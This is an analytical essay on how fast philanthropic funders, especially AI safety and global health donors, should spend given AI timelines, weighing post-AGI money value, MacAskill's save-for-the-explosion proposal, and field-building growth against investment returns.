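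AI companies could also lose their value while AI kept advancing. Cheap rival models might destroy their profits, or a government might shut one company down in favour of another, a possibility Chen raised. Rising interest rates could also hurt them. Robertson quotes an analyst who expects real yields to keep climbing until they deter the borrowing that is driving them up. Safety work would not clearly become less urgent in any of these cases.

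A funder that can sell its AI shares can escape this risk by moving the money into other investments, so it doesn't have to spend faster. But non-AI shares may offer less protection than usual. Anthropic employees who spoke to one of Chen's respondents seemed to think that an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy. Inflation-protected government bonds would be safer, and their real yield of 3% is higher than it has been for most of the past 18 years. The funder can also pay several years of a grant in advance, so that the organisation has reserves if the funder's wealth collapses.

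## What philanthropic money could buy after transformative AI

For a funder with logarithmic value and a seven-year median timeline, the best spending rate was 10.4% a year if transformative AI makes money useless and 0.5% if money stays just as useful. NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* reported that OpenAI warned its investors that the role of money after AGI is hard to predict, and suggested that they think of an investment as a kind of donation. OpenAI has since restructured. According to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, it filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026, so outsiders could not check whether the filing repeated the warning.

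What a saved dollar is worth depends on which of five outcomes follows:

- Humans die out or lose control of AI.
- AI creates such abundance that few needs remain unmet.
- Owning capital matters more, because human labour earns little.
- Governments or others seize private wealth or tax it heavily.
- AI changes the economy slowly, and money works much as it does now.

### Purchasing power and usefulness

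A dollar's purchasing power is the amount of goods and services it can buy. How useful a dollar is to a donor also depends on how much good those purchases still do. If smallpox vaccine became a hundred times cheaper, a dollar would buy a hundred times as many doses but save almost nobody, because the disease no longer circulates.

L Rudolf L (2024) argued in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that money will be far better at buying results once AI can replace human workers. Several readers replied on LessWrong that this doesn't make saving a good plan. One asked what anyone could do with a whole planet that they couldn't do with half of one. Another distinguished wants that a modest sum can satisfy from "scope sensitive" aims, where more resources always achieve more.

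A donor who wants everyone to have enough food can fully achieve that aim, while one who wants as many people as possible to live good lives can always use more money. But even the second donor's savings add little if the people who hold power after AGI share that aim, since they will pay for it themselves. Saved money is most useful for aims that few other rich people or governments care about.

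### Extinction and abundance

If AI kills everyone, saved money is worth nothing. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Amodei's estimate is better evidence of what insiders believe than the prospectus is, because companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted more than 90 pages of them.

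Money could also become worthless while people are still alive. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared expecting a superintelligence to respect human property law with waving a handwritten ownership claim at the sea. Mowshowitz adds that property law might not protect humans even if AI systems obeyed it, because AIs that can own property will invest better than people and eventually hold nearly all of it.

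In a world of abundance, a saved dollar would do little good even though it could buy a great deal. L Rudolf L calculated that American billionaires would have to become about 70,000 times richer, which is 16 doublings, before 1% of their wealth could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. This would take four years if their wealth doubled every three months, but more than 160 years at today's stock market returns of about 7% a year.

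Someone would still have to provide the money. Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax would keep everyone in great comfort, as long as humans can still enforce it. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, consider a world in which the rich voluntarily support everyone else, but they know of nobody who proposes relying on that. A donor's savings would be much more useful if society were rich enough to end poverty but chose not to.

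### A world where capital matters more

L Rudolf L argues that talent is surprisingly hard to buy today. The best people are rare and hard to recognise, and many care more about their own projects than about pay. After transformative AI, anyone with enough computing power could run copies of the best AI worker, which would remove all these obstacles. People without capital would lose their main source of influence, because nobody would need their labour.

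*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, developed the economics a year later. It starts from the fact that machines have always needed workers. A third hammer adds little when there are only two hands to use them, so as capital accumulates, returns on it fall and wages rise. This has helped keep capital's share of income in rich countries between 20% and 40%. If robots can do all the work, an extra robot stays useful however many there are, and capital's share rises towards 100%. The people and institutions that save the most then own more and more of the world.

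Trammell and Patel expect charitable foundations to be among the winners, especially those that commit to spending slowly. American foundations must pay out 5% a year, but one that earned 30% on the rest would still grow by about 24% a year.

This is the best argument that patience could be worthwhile after transformative AI, but it depends on many assumptions. Trammell and Patel say they are only exploring what follows from full automation, and they later clarified that people might still work, perhaps for very high wages. Mowshowitz accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but finds the premises absurd, including that humans remain the main owners of capital and that governments respect property claims forever, even to whole galaxies. One reader of *Capital in the 22nd Century* added that fast change creates new kinds of capital, which AIs would recognise before human investors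 did.

A donor also has to own assets that contribute to an automated economy. Trammell and Patel point out that an ordinary house in Kansas City contributes nothing to one.

L Rudolf L's essay urges readers to do something ambitious now, while individuals can still change the world. According to a note added to the essay, its main concern is that society will have less reason to care about people. L Rudolf L does not treat the argument as a reason to save, and told LessWrong readers that whether to save for AGI was not the question of interest.

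### Seizure and taxes

Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, describes how a government could take control of an AI company without paying its full price. Two special shares control Anthropic. One lets a trust appoint most of the board and the other gives the founders 50.1% of the votes, but neither carries a claim on the company's value. The government could seize only those two shares and argue that it owed far less than the $1.4 trillion Anthropic hoped to be worth. Donors would keep their ordinary shares, but these might lose much of their value. Porcaro thinks donors could have a surprisingly weak case for compensation. He considers a seizure unlikely soon, and a court might reject such a novel approach.

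Ordinary wealth taxes are a smaller threat. In November 2026, Californians rejected a one-time tax of 5% on most of billionaires' wealth (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). They also passed a measure that makes such taxes much harder to enact (ABC News, 2026, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*). Even if the tax had passed, a donor with $10 billion would have lost at most $500 million, and AI shares can lose much more than 5% of their value in a bad month. Hwang (2026) reports in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* that a union behind the proposal plans to try again in 2028.

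It is unclear whether AI would make heavy taxation more likely. L Rudolf L cites a history of inequality that found only war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics have greatly reduced it. Trammell and Patel think redistribution could become easier, as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. But investors could also escape taxes more easily. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, the investor can put all new investment in the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about a decade. At a 100% return, this would take less than a year.

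Owners can also lose their wealth legally. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, a LessWrong post, describes a hypothetical in which some nobles make the kingdom's laws and finances so complicated that the others lose everything through due process. The author worries that AI could do the same to today's investors.

Seizure may hurt some causes more than others. If a government taxes fortunes and gives the money to poor people, a global health donor loses savings, but the poor also need them less. But if it seizes an AI company to win an arms race, an AI safety donor invested in that company loses savings just as the danger grows.

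### A slow transition

The economist Brian Albrecht thinks Trammell and Patel skipped a likely stage, in which capital's share of income might rise to 50%, 60% or even 70% and then stop (Albrecht 2026, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*). For the share to reach 100%, either humans must have no advantage at any task, or returns must stay high enough to attract new saving forever, however much capital already exists.

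Rapid progress also makes existing capital lose value faster, because new machines make old ones obsolete. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value each year, compared with the 5% to 10% that economists used to assume for capital in general. A chip that earns 35% of its price in a year would therefore gain its owner only about 5%. In this outcome, saved money would earn returns close to today's, and many of the problems donors fund now would remain.

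### An expected-value example

Suppose a global health donor can give $1 million now, which does $1 million worth of good, or save it until after transformative AI. The numbers below are invented, although the 15% chance of extinction or loss of control is within Amodei's range.

| Outcome | Chance | What the saved $1 million buys, at today's prices | Usefulness of each dollar's worth, compared with today | Value of the savings |
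|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or loss of control | 15% | $0 | 0% | $0 |
| Abundance | 20% | $50 million | 0.2% | $0.1 million |
| Capital matters more | 20% | $20 million | 20% | $4 million |
| Seizure or heavy taxation | 10% | $0.2 million | 50% | $0.1 million |
| Slow transition | 35% | $1.5 million | 80% | $1.2 million |

On average, the savings buy about $14.5 million worth of goods and labor but do only as much good as $1.25 million spent today. More than two thirds of this average purchasing power comes from the abundant world, where the donor can hardly use it.

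Saving beats giving now by 25%, but 64% of the savings' total value comes from the world where capital matters more. If a dollar's worth of help in that world is 10% as useful as it is today, rather than 20%, the savings are worth $0.85 million and giving now is better. The two options are equal at about 14%, and nobody can estimate the usefulness of help in that world precisely enough to know whether it is above or below that figure.

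### When one outcome dominates

Some people expect far larger gains. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that a company that built AGI might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything that anyone could ever reach. Suppose the donor moves one percentage point of probability from the slow transition to a world where each saved dollar does 10,000 times as much good as a dollar today. The expected value of saving rises from $1.25 million to about $101 million, and nearly all of it comes from that one outcome.

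The arithmetic is valid, because a small chance of an enormous benefit can be worth more than a likely small one, but the inputs are the problem. According to the post *OpenAI moves to complete potentially the largest theft*, the economist Anton Korinek estimated that AGI could be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion. One LessWrong commenter put the world's wealth at $500 trillion, so even Korinek's highest figure is only about 140 times that.

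Diminishing returns shrink the multiplier further. If all the money for a cause grows M-fold, each saved dollar does M^(1−η) times as much good as a dollar spent today, where η measures how quickly returns diminish. When M is 10,000, the multiplier is 100 if η is 0.5, but only 1 if η is 1. The multiplier can therefore be huge only if the donor gets rich while other funders of the same cause do not, or if returns to the cause hardly diminish.

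The 1% is also a guess. For the savings to do this much good, humans must stay in control, governments must honour old property claims, the fund must keep its aims, and nobody else must be willing to pay for those aims. If each condition has a 30% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about 0.8%. If each has a 10% chance, the combined chance is 0.01%, and the expected value of saving drops from about $82 million to about $2.25 million.

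An enormous future also makes some grants today more valuable. The donor's $1 million is two billionths of the world's wealth. If there is a 1% chance that it becomes the same share of a vast future, saving it secures at most one part in 50 billion of that future's value. A grant for AI safety does better if it raises the chance of a good future by more than one in 50 billion. Suppose $1 billion of safety grants lowers the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points. Each $1 million then lowers it by one in 100 million, which is 500 times the reduction needed to beat saving. The size of the future doesn't affect this comparison, so it can't be a reason to save instead of funding safety work now.

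### Why global health and AI safety donors may disagree

An AI safety donor could accept all the probabilities and purchasing-power figures in the table and still decide to give now. In the abundant world, AI is already safe, so the savings are worth nothing to this donor. In the world where capital matters more, the greatest danger has probably passed, and the donor might value the $20 million worth of work at $1 million. After a seizure, the savings might be worth $20,000. In a slow transition, the danger may still lie ahead, so the full $1.5 million is useful. The expected value of the savings is then about $0.73 million.

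Global health donors have more reason to expect their cause to outlast the arrival of AI. ScienceMon's worry that nobody will need help in 2040 applies only if AI leads to extinction or abundance, which together have a 35% chance in the example. If capital matters more, poor countries could need help for much longer. They have grown quickly by importing machines and methods that make their workers more productive, and Trammell and Patel expect this growth to slow or end once robots can do the work. Each country's income would then depend mainly on how much capital it had at the start. Natural resources would help little because they earn only about 5% of the world's income.

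A higher risk of extinction also affects the two donors differently. It makes saved money less valuable to both. But it makes AI safety grants more valuable today, because they are meant to reduce that risk, and global health grants less valuable, since a child saved from malaria may have fewer years to live. A global health donor who becomes more pessimistic about AI therefore has less reason to spend faster than an AI safety donor does.

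The AI safety donor's $0.73 million includes only what money can do after transformative AI arrives. It leaves out anything the donor could buy during the transition, including cheap AI labour for safety research.

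## The proposal to save most money for the intelligence explosion

Cheap AI labour is central to Will MacAskill's case for holding back most philanthropic money until the intelligence explosion and spending it then. He set out the idea in July 2026 in a conversation with Tom Davidson on Forethought's podcast, which described it as early-stage research. It rests on five premises:

1. Large donors who take transformative AI seriously can expect their investments to grow 10-fold to 100-fold.
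2. The arrival of AGI is not a deadline, because money can still do a lot of good while the explosion is under way.
3. AI systems that can fully replace human workers will remove the hiring limit that keeps charities from growing quickly.
4. Some goods will be unusually cheap for donors who adapt faster than large institutions.
5. Donors can bind their future selves, so that a long wait doesn't change what the money is for.

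MacAskill wants donors to keep giving in the meantime. In remarks quoted by Manifund, he estimates that current good opportunities total hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That fits his draft figure of 5% by the end of 2029. A funder with $20 billion would give $1 billion over a little more than three years, or about $300 million a year. Under Manifund's figure of 30% to 50%, the same funder would give $1.8 billion to $3 billion a year.

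### Growing fortunes and growing competition

Investors may already have priced in fast AI progress. One commenter on Manifund's reply, who holds as many AI investments as possible, wrote that if high returns were easy to get, anyone able to follow MacAskill's advice should start a rival to the trading firm Jane Street. Manifund accepts that the returns could be very high but expects total giving to grow even faster, because many people with shares in AI companies haven't yet made the donations they promised. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the share offerings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

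Manifund gives the example of a donor whose $1 billion would be half of this year's funding. While the donor waits for that money to grow tenfold, $100 billion a year of new giving also grows tenfold, so the donor's $10 billion ends up as 1% of a trillion-dollar total. If a donor's impact is proportional to their share of all funding, waiting reduces this donor's impact by 98%.

AI safety funding will probably be far below a trillion dollars a year. If the roughly $370 billion that Ransohoff attributed to the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors grows tenfold, its owners give away 5% a year, and 15% of that goes to AI safety, the new money comes to $28 billion a year. The donor's $10 billion would then be about a quarter of the total. Waiting would have halved the donor's share, but cheap AI labour could outweigh that loss.

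### What cheap AI labour would buy

MacAskill and Davidson suggest having AI researchers work on fields that donors want to advance ahead of others, which they call "differential intellectual development". Their examples include defence against biological threats, information security, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. They also mention two neglected theoretical fields: population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, and social choice theory, which studies how groups can combine their members' preferences.

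Cheaper labour doesn't necessarily make a saved dollar more valuable. Suppose a dollar buys A times as much work as it does today, and the whole field spends c dollars a year. With the same value function as in the earlier spending formula, an extra dollar is worth:

A^(1−η) × c^(−η)

When η is 1, A drops out, for the same reason that the investment return does in that formula. The table applies this to the donor above, whose money grows tenfold while the field's yearly spending rises from $2 billion to $38 billion. A value of 1 in the table means that saving a dollar does as much good as spending it today. The figures leave out the risk that the money becomes useless.

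| η | Value of a saved dollar at today's labour costs | Value if labour is 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |

Cheap labour turns a slight advantage for saving into a fivefold one if η is 0.7, the value Cook and Corlouer used for research, but it doesn't help the case for saving if η is 1 or more.

This calculation assumes that research done before the explosion and research done during it are separate goods. If they are interchangeable, so that a result found in 2026 is worth no more than the same result found in 2031, η no longer matters. The saved dollar grows to ten dollars, each of which buys 100 times as much research, so the donor gets 1,000 times as much by waiting. Even a 1% chance that the money will still be usable would justify saving it. A donor who expects AI to do research cheaply should therefore pay today mainly for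 work that can't wait or that AI won't be able to do.

Some important work can't wait. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and that people cannot always leave the resulting problems to later AI systems, because some problems arise early and some opportunities to deal with them close early. In the comments on Manifund's reply, Denkenberger gave growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories as examples of slow work. Adding AI researchers would not shorten the growing season that a crop trial takes. Denkenberger expects the risks of nuclear war and pandemics to rise a lot close to AGI, so this work has to be done before then.

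MacAskill and Davidson also expect relative prices to shift once thinking becomes cheap, creating a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains". They think the patent system would stop making sense. A patent lets an inventor charge high prices for years, partly to recover the cost of research. If AI systems could produce the same invention for very little money, a donor could pay for it and give it away. Governments and large foundations would need time to change their rules, so a faster donor could find the bargains first.

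These savings depend on how much of a project's cost is thinking. Suppose thinking becomes 100 times cheaper. If it made up half of a project's cost, the project would still cost about half as much as before, because laboratories, trials and factories would be no cheaper. If it made up 99%, the project would cost about a fiftieth as much. The savings are therefore larger for population ethics than for vaccines, although a new ethical theory does little good until people accept it.

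Donors may also be unable to buy AI labour. During an intelligence explosion, AI companies would want computing power for their own AI researchers, and might outbid charities for it or refuse to sell access to their best systems. MacAskill and Davidson discuss a similar danger that only a small elite, rather than the public, would have access to superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice.

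### Would the explosion be too late?

Zvi Mowshowitz called MacAskill's position "bonkers" in a response quoted under Manifund's reply. He thinks anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as quickly as possible to make it go well. By the time the investments have paid off, he argues, people may be dead or have permanently lost, or they may be winning, in which case funding will be plentiful and the points of greatest influence will have passed. He doesn't object to hedging across different futures or to personal saving, but he adds that investing in AI may speed up the problem.

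Mowshowitz's argument is strongest against saving until the explosion is over. MacAskill wants to spend most of the money during it, when the outcome may still be undecided. Donors could have a lot to do if the explosion takes several years and involves many companies and governments, but if it takes a few months inside one company, the important decisions might be made before they finish choosing their grants. Denkenberger remarked that MacAskill hardly discusses risk in the podcast.

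Manifund objects that MacAskill describes a world in which humans have already lost influence. MacAskill suggests that a donor could even "offload" the running of a foundation to an aligned AI, meaning one that reliably does what people want. Manifund replies that handing an AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) makes the broader complaint that the movement MacAskill helped to found has become too open to handing the future to AI.

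Manifund's objection is a good one for alignment research, which a donor can safely leave to an AI only if someone has already aligned the AI or can check its work. The objection is weaker for a vaccine or a security tool, which people can test without trusting the system that designed it. Manifund also notes that AI can already do many tasks, so donors can start using it for good while humans still have some control.

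The proposal also depends on when the explosion begins. Lifland and colleagues think an AI that outperforms the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and the Metaculus median for general AI implies a more than 40% chance that it arrives before 2030. If the explosion starts in 2028, donors following MacAskill's principle would spend most of their money then, rather than 5% by the end of 2029. A plan to spend 5% makes sense for the years before the explosion, or for a donor who is nearly sure that it won't start before 2030.

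Suppose a donor gives 5% of their money by the end of 2029 if the intelligence explosion hasn't started, and 50% if it has. With a 40% chance that it has, the donor should expect to give 23% by then, which is much closer to Manifund's range. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (MacAskill and Taylor, 2026) disputes the assumption that people have more influence if AI arrives soon, so a donor might still plan mainly for a later explosion.

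### Keeping the money for its original purpose

A donor who plans to give away $20 billion during the intelligence explosion may change their mind when the time comes. Many very rich people already give far less than their stated aims would suggest, according to *Slow Philanthropy*, an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. To address this, MacAskill and Davidson propose that donors irrevocably hand control to independent foundations bound by a constitution. In Forethought's October 2026 episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures*, MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor went further and discussed why wealthy donors should consider handing off much of their giving to other people.

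This protects the money from the donor's own change of heart, but the new trustees' priorities can shift too. A constitution also has to be written before anyone knows what the explosion will look like. If it lists specific projects, it may rule out the bargains that justified waiting, and if it only requires the trustees to do good, it hardly constrains them. It needs a rule for recognising when the explosion has begun. Without one, the trustees could keep waiting for better AI workers and higher returns until it was too late to spend the money well.

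### Learning that takes calendar time

MacAskill worries that his whole argument might fail if scaling up philanthropy requires step-by-step learning from real-world experience that no amount of AI labour can speed up. A funder that needs nine months to make grants, see what happens and revise its plans can complete four cycles by the end of 2029 if it starts now, but only two full cycles if it waits for an explosion that lasts two years. By then it would also be spending far more, with the $20 billion funder going from $300 million to $9.5 billion a year even without investment gains.

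Manifund uses the same point to argue for giving now. It doubts that donors can move quickly from small sums to huge ones, and cites MacKenzie Scott, who has given away billions of dollars since her divorce from Amazon's founder, as the classic example. But it doesn't assess the results of her grants, so the example is weak evidence. MacAskill and Davidson warn of the opposite danger, that overspending attracts grifters or distorts the field. A fund that must spend $9.5 billion a year at short notice seems more exposed to this than one that has increased its grants gradually.

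MacAskill makes an exception for spending that prepares a donor to give more, and more effectively, during the intelligence explosion. He thinks such grants will often be the best use of money, better than ordinary grants or investments. Manifund mostly agrees but sees little difference between preparatory grants and ordinary ones, since an ordinary grant also helps an organisation grow, and the donor learns from it.

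Preparation is easy to justify on a small scale. A donor who spends 5% of a fund on it breaks even if the other 95% then does about 5.3% more good, whatever the investment return. Spending 30% requires a 43% improvement, and spending 50% requires the remaining money to do twice as much good. These thresholds assume that each dollar does the same amount of good. If returns diminish with an η of 0.7, the thresholds fall to 1.6%, 11% and 23%. The early grants also do some good directly, which lowers the thresholds further. Manifund's range is therefore plausible if learning to give away billions well takes years, but hard to defend as preparation if a good team could learn it in six months.

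MacAskill thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. They can also help prepare for much larger donations. jefftk expects people who made money in the AI boom to give more soon, and thinks early donations can set up organisations to spend that money more effectively. It isn't obvious why large donors haven't already made the best of these grants. Small donors may know of promising people whom big foundations have overlooked, or large donors may be giving too little.

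Manifund agrees that large donors are giving too little, and thinks they could do better than giving an extra few hundred million dollars a year to charities that work on existential risk. It points out that $20 billion will go into the 2026 American election, and probably much more into the next presidential one, and that wise leaders would be extremely valuable during an intelligence explosion. It also suggests giving $100 million to its own regranting programme, where chosen individuals decide on the grants, and, less seriously, buying Hampshire College. These ideas show that a donor could spend the money, but Manifund doesn't estimate how much good any of them would do. American law also bars charitable foundations and donor-advised funds from paying for election campaigns, so money already in them can't be used for this.

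### Why they disagree

Carol N, who posted Manifund's reply on the forum, attributed the disagreement to different views about how much the value of the future could vary if humanity survives. She says MacAskill believes most futures in which humanity survives fall far short of the best possible one, which would make improving them more important than preventing extinction.

The arithmetic supports her. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% and the average surviving future has 10% of the value of the best one. Removing all the risk would gain 2% of the best future's value in expectation, while making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72%. If the average surviving future instead had 90% of the best one's value, removing the risk would gain 18% and improving the surviving futures would gain 8%. With a 20% risk, the two gains are equal when the average surviving future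 has 80% of the best one's value.

A donor also needs to know whether money can still influence events during the intelligence explosion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that granting $1 billion today lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Saving the money instead adds 0.1% of the best future's value, but only if humanity survives and donors still have influence. Each unit of good in the table is 0.001% of the best future's value.

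| Chance of catastrophe | Average surviving future, compared with the best | Chance that donors' influence lasts, if humanity survives | Good done by giving now | Good done by saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 50% | 10 | 40 |
| 20% | 90% | 50% | 90 | 40 |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 10 | 8 |
| 60% | 10% | 50% | 10 | 20 |

With the first set of assumptions, saving does four times as much good as giving now. Giving now does more good if surviving futures are nearly all good, or if donors have only a 10% chance of keeping their influence. Saving still does more good when the risk of catastrophe rises to 60%, but only under the table's assumption that $1 billion always removes the same amount of risk. If $1 billion removes a fixed fraction of the risk instead, it lowers a 60% risk by 0.3 percentage points, and giving now does 30 units of good while saving does 20.

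Even a donor who cares mostly about how good the future is if humanity survives may have reasons to act early. MacAskill and Moorhouse list concentration of power and value lock-in among the challenges of an intelligence explosion. If a small group could take permanent control in the first months of the explosion, such donors would need to support safeguards beforehand. The case for saving is stronger if people don't yet know what to aim for. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that AI companies have no vision of how humans could live well alongside trillions of AI beings, and that he himself has "no clue" what a good society of that kind would look like.

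Funders could test parts of the dispute by giving $100 million to regranting, which would use 0.5% of a $20 billion fund. If the last grants chosen did nearly as much good as the first, MacAskill's estimate of today's opportunities would be too low. Manifund's 30% figure would look too high if much of the money went to weak projects. Funders could also give the same charitable project to human and AI teams. If the AI team got equally good results in a tenth of the time, MacAskill could worry less about slow learning. Starting early would matter more if both teams spent most of their time waiting for trials, permits or other people's decisions.

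AI companies will also provide evidence. If they sell their most capable systems to outsiders soon after building them, donors can expect to hire AI workers when it matters. Long delays would favour Mowshowitz's view that influence will have passed. A serious loss of control over an AI system should push donors towards spending sooner, while reliable ways to check whether an AI is aligned would make saving safer. Two donors could agree on all the evidence about AI and still choose very different spending rates, because none of it would show how good the average surviving future is.

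## Whether early field-building grows faster than invested money

Donors who want to spend early often argue that a dollar spent today on recruiting and training people for AI safety yields more useful work by the time transformative AI arrives than the same dollar invested and spent later. This could be true for a donor who holds index funds but false for one who holds AI shares, which might grow faster. It also depends on how many recruits would have joined without the donor's money.

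### What makes work worth more early or late

The philosopher Toby Ord set out the main considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), when the field was tiny. He gave one reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may discover that another risk mattered more, policy work would have achieved more, or mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

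He gave four reasons to act early:

- **Course setting:** A field heading in the wrong direction wastes less if it turns sooner.
- **Self-improvement:** People who learn a skill early have longer to use it.
- **Growth:** Early recruits can bring in others. Ord thought an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work.
- **Serial depth:** Some work has stages that must follow one another, as with the floors of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure of this one, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

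Ord counted investing money as a kind of growth too, so his account doesn't settle whether field-building or invested money grows faster. A donor can direct money to whatever turns out to matter, while a person trained in one research method is harder to redirect. Recruiting has the advantage of speed. Ord expected a young movement to grow by more than 10% a year until the people most open to its ideas had joined, and then to level off. He also warned that fast growth could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

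Ord advised recruiting first, building up flexible resources next, and leaving most technical research until later. He assumed that AI was 25 to 35 years away. The timeline is still almost the same for a donor who trusts the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose median is 2050. But a donor who trusts the Metaculus median of November 2030 has four years and, by Ord's reasoning, should mostly be funding direct work by now.

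Recruiting and research are also hard to separate. A commenter on Ord's essay argued in 2014 that a movement needs interesting research to attract researchers, and that only talking about doing research attracts "people who like to talk about research".

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) replied that uncertainty about when AI will arrive favours more direct research early on. If AI comes soon, few people will have had time to work on the problem, so each extra year of work counts for more. Cotton-Barratt compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years later, using the median guesses of a few colleagues. They guessed that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that it was 1.5 times as clear what would help with the early problem, and that the late problem would eventually receive ten times as much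 work. Multiplying these numbers makes extra work on the early problem about 3.3 times as valuable as extra work on the late one.

Cotton-Barratt instead assumed that work on each problem attracts more work, so that a 1% increase today means 1% more at every later date. This reversed the result, making work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one. The likelihoods have changed since 2015. If early and late arrival are now equally likely and the other guesses still hold, work on the early problem is 15 times as valuable in the first model and 3 times as valuable in the second.

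### A model with both money and people

*A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere and Trammell, 2021) describes a movement with both money and members. Members can do direct work, recruit, or earn money to donate. The movement can keep its money invested or spend it on direct work and recruitment, and in one version of the model it can also hire outsiders. Members leave or die at a steady rate, and everyone's productivity rises by γ a year.

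The main result applies to patient movements, here meaning those with δ less than r − γη. Under Sempere and Trammell's assumptions about recruiting, if such a movement follows the best plan, its membership eventually levels off while its money keeps growing. Membership levels off because more people leave as the movement grows, while recruiting gets steadily harder. For example, if 5% of members leave each year and the movement can never recruit more than 1,000 people a year, it can't sustain more than 20,000 members.

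In the model, spending on recruitment and spending on direct work both keep growing, but almost always at different rates, so one of them eventually takes nearly all the money. If recruitment does, the movement ends up in what Sempere and Trammell call a "Ponzi-esque" state. This long-run result doesn't mean that recruiting is always better than direct work. In *How valuable is movement growth?*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) considered it obvious that recruiting can't always be better.

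An AI safety funder may not count as patient. With a 5% return, productivity growth of 2% and an η of 1, a movement is patient only if δ is below 3%. If AI's arrival makes the movement's resources useless, δ + h replaces δ in this test, and a seven-year median timeline puts it at 10.4%. The median would have to be at least 28 years away for the movement to count as patient.

Dickens objected that the model accounts for members leaving but not for the loss of money, although donors drift away too. Trammell agreed that this matters and said it amounts to a lower return on capital, which makes it harder for any movement to count as patient. Sempere added that the levelling-off depends on how quickly recruiting gets harder. If money could always buy another recruit, membership could keep growing. Sempere and Trammell also left out research that makes later work more effective, and any ability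 to reduce near-term extinction risk, which is the main thing AI safety donors are paying for.

Two earlier drafts are more favourable to recruiting. In *Research and Movement Building for Utility Maximizers* (2020), Sempere wagered that an extra dollar generally does much more good in movement building than in investments, though he said his results had limited practical use. In *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (2020), he simulated a movement with $10 billion and 100,000 members, and the share of members working as recruiters slowly rose to only about 0.5%. He also had to assume diminishing returns to recruiting. Without them, if recruits cost far less than they later contribute to further recruiting, the best plan is a recruiting loop that quickly "takes over the world".

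Dickens tried a rougher calculation in the comments on *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*. A reader, Alex HT, had asked how people should divide their time between safety research and expanding the field. Dickens reused the 2021 model with a 20% yearly return on building capacity, a median AGI date of 2050, and a field with 1% of the capacity it would probably need. The best plan in this model was to only build capacity until 2050, then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research.

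Compound growth helps explain this result. At 20% a year, capacity grows almost 200-fold in 29 years, so 1% of the required amount becomes nearly 200%. But under this plan, no safety research happens in the half of futures where AGI arrives before 2050. Over the four years to November 2030, the same growth would turn 1% into only 2%. Dickens got a similar answer from a version in which researchers keep working after their first decade, but wasn't sure that the calculation captured the problem correctly.

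### Three, seven and fifteen years

The number of people doing technical AI safety research grew from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). That is growth of 26% a year. The table compares a field growing at this rate with money that earns 7% or 50% a year. It assumes that a dollar of training produces a dollar's worth of research capacity after two years, and that this capacity then grows at the same rate as the field.

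| What happens to $1 | After 3 years | After 7 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested at 7% | $1.23 | $1.61 | $2.76 |
| Invested at 50% | $3.38 | $17.09 | $438 |
| Spent on a field growing at 26%, after a two-year lag | $1.26 | $3.18 | $20.18 |

Field-building overtakes the 7% investment just before the end of year three and is far ahead by year fifteen, but it never catches up with the 50% investment. So even if two donors agree about everything else, one with AI shares might keep them, while one whose money is in an ordinary share fund might give to a training programme.

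The fifteen-year column mostly shows how implausible fast growth rates become when compounded for that long. At 50% a year, the $370 billion that Ransohoff attributed to the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors would become $162 trillion, about a third of the world wealth estimate quoted earlier. At 26%, the 1,100 people the growth analysis counted in AI safety in 2025 would become about 35,000. Sempere's examples of fast-growing movements, including early Christianity and climate activism, grew by roughly 2% to 10% a year.

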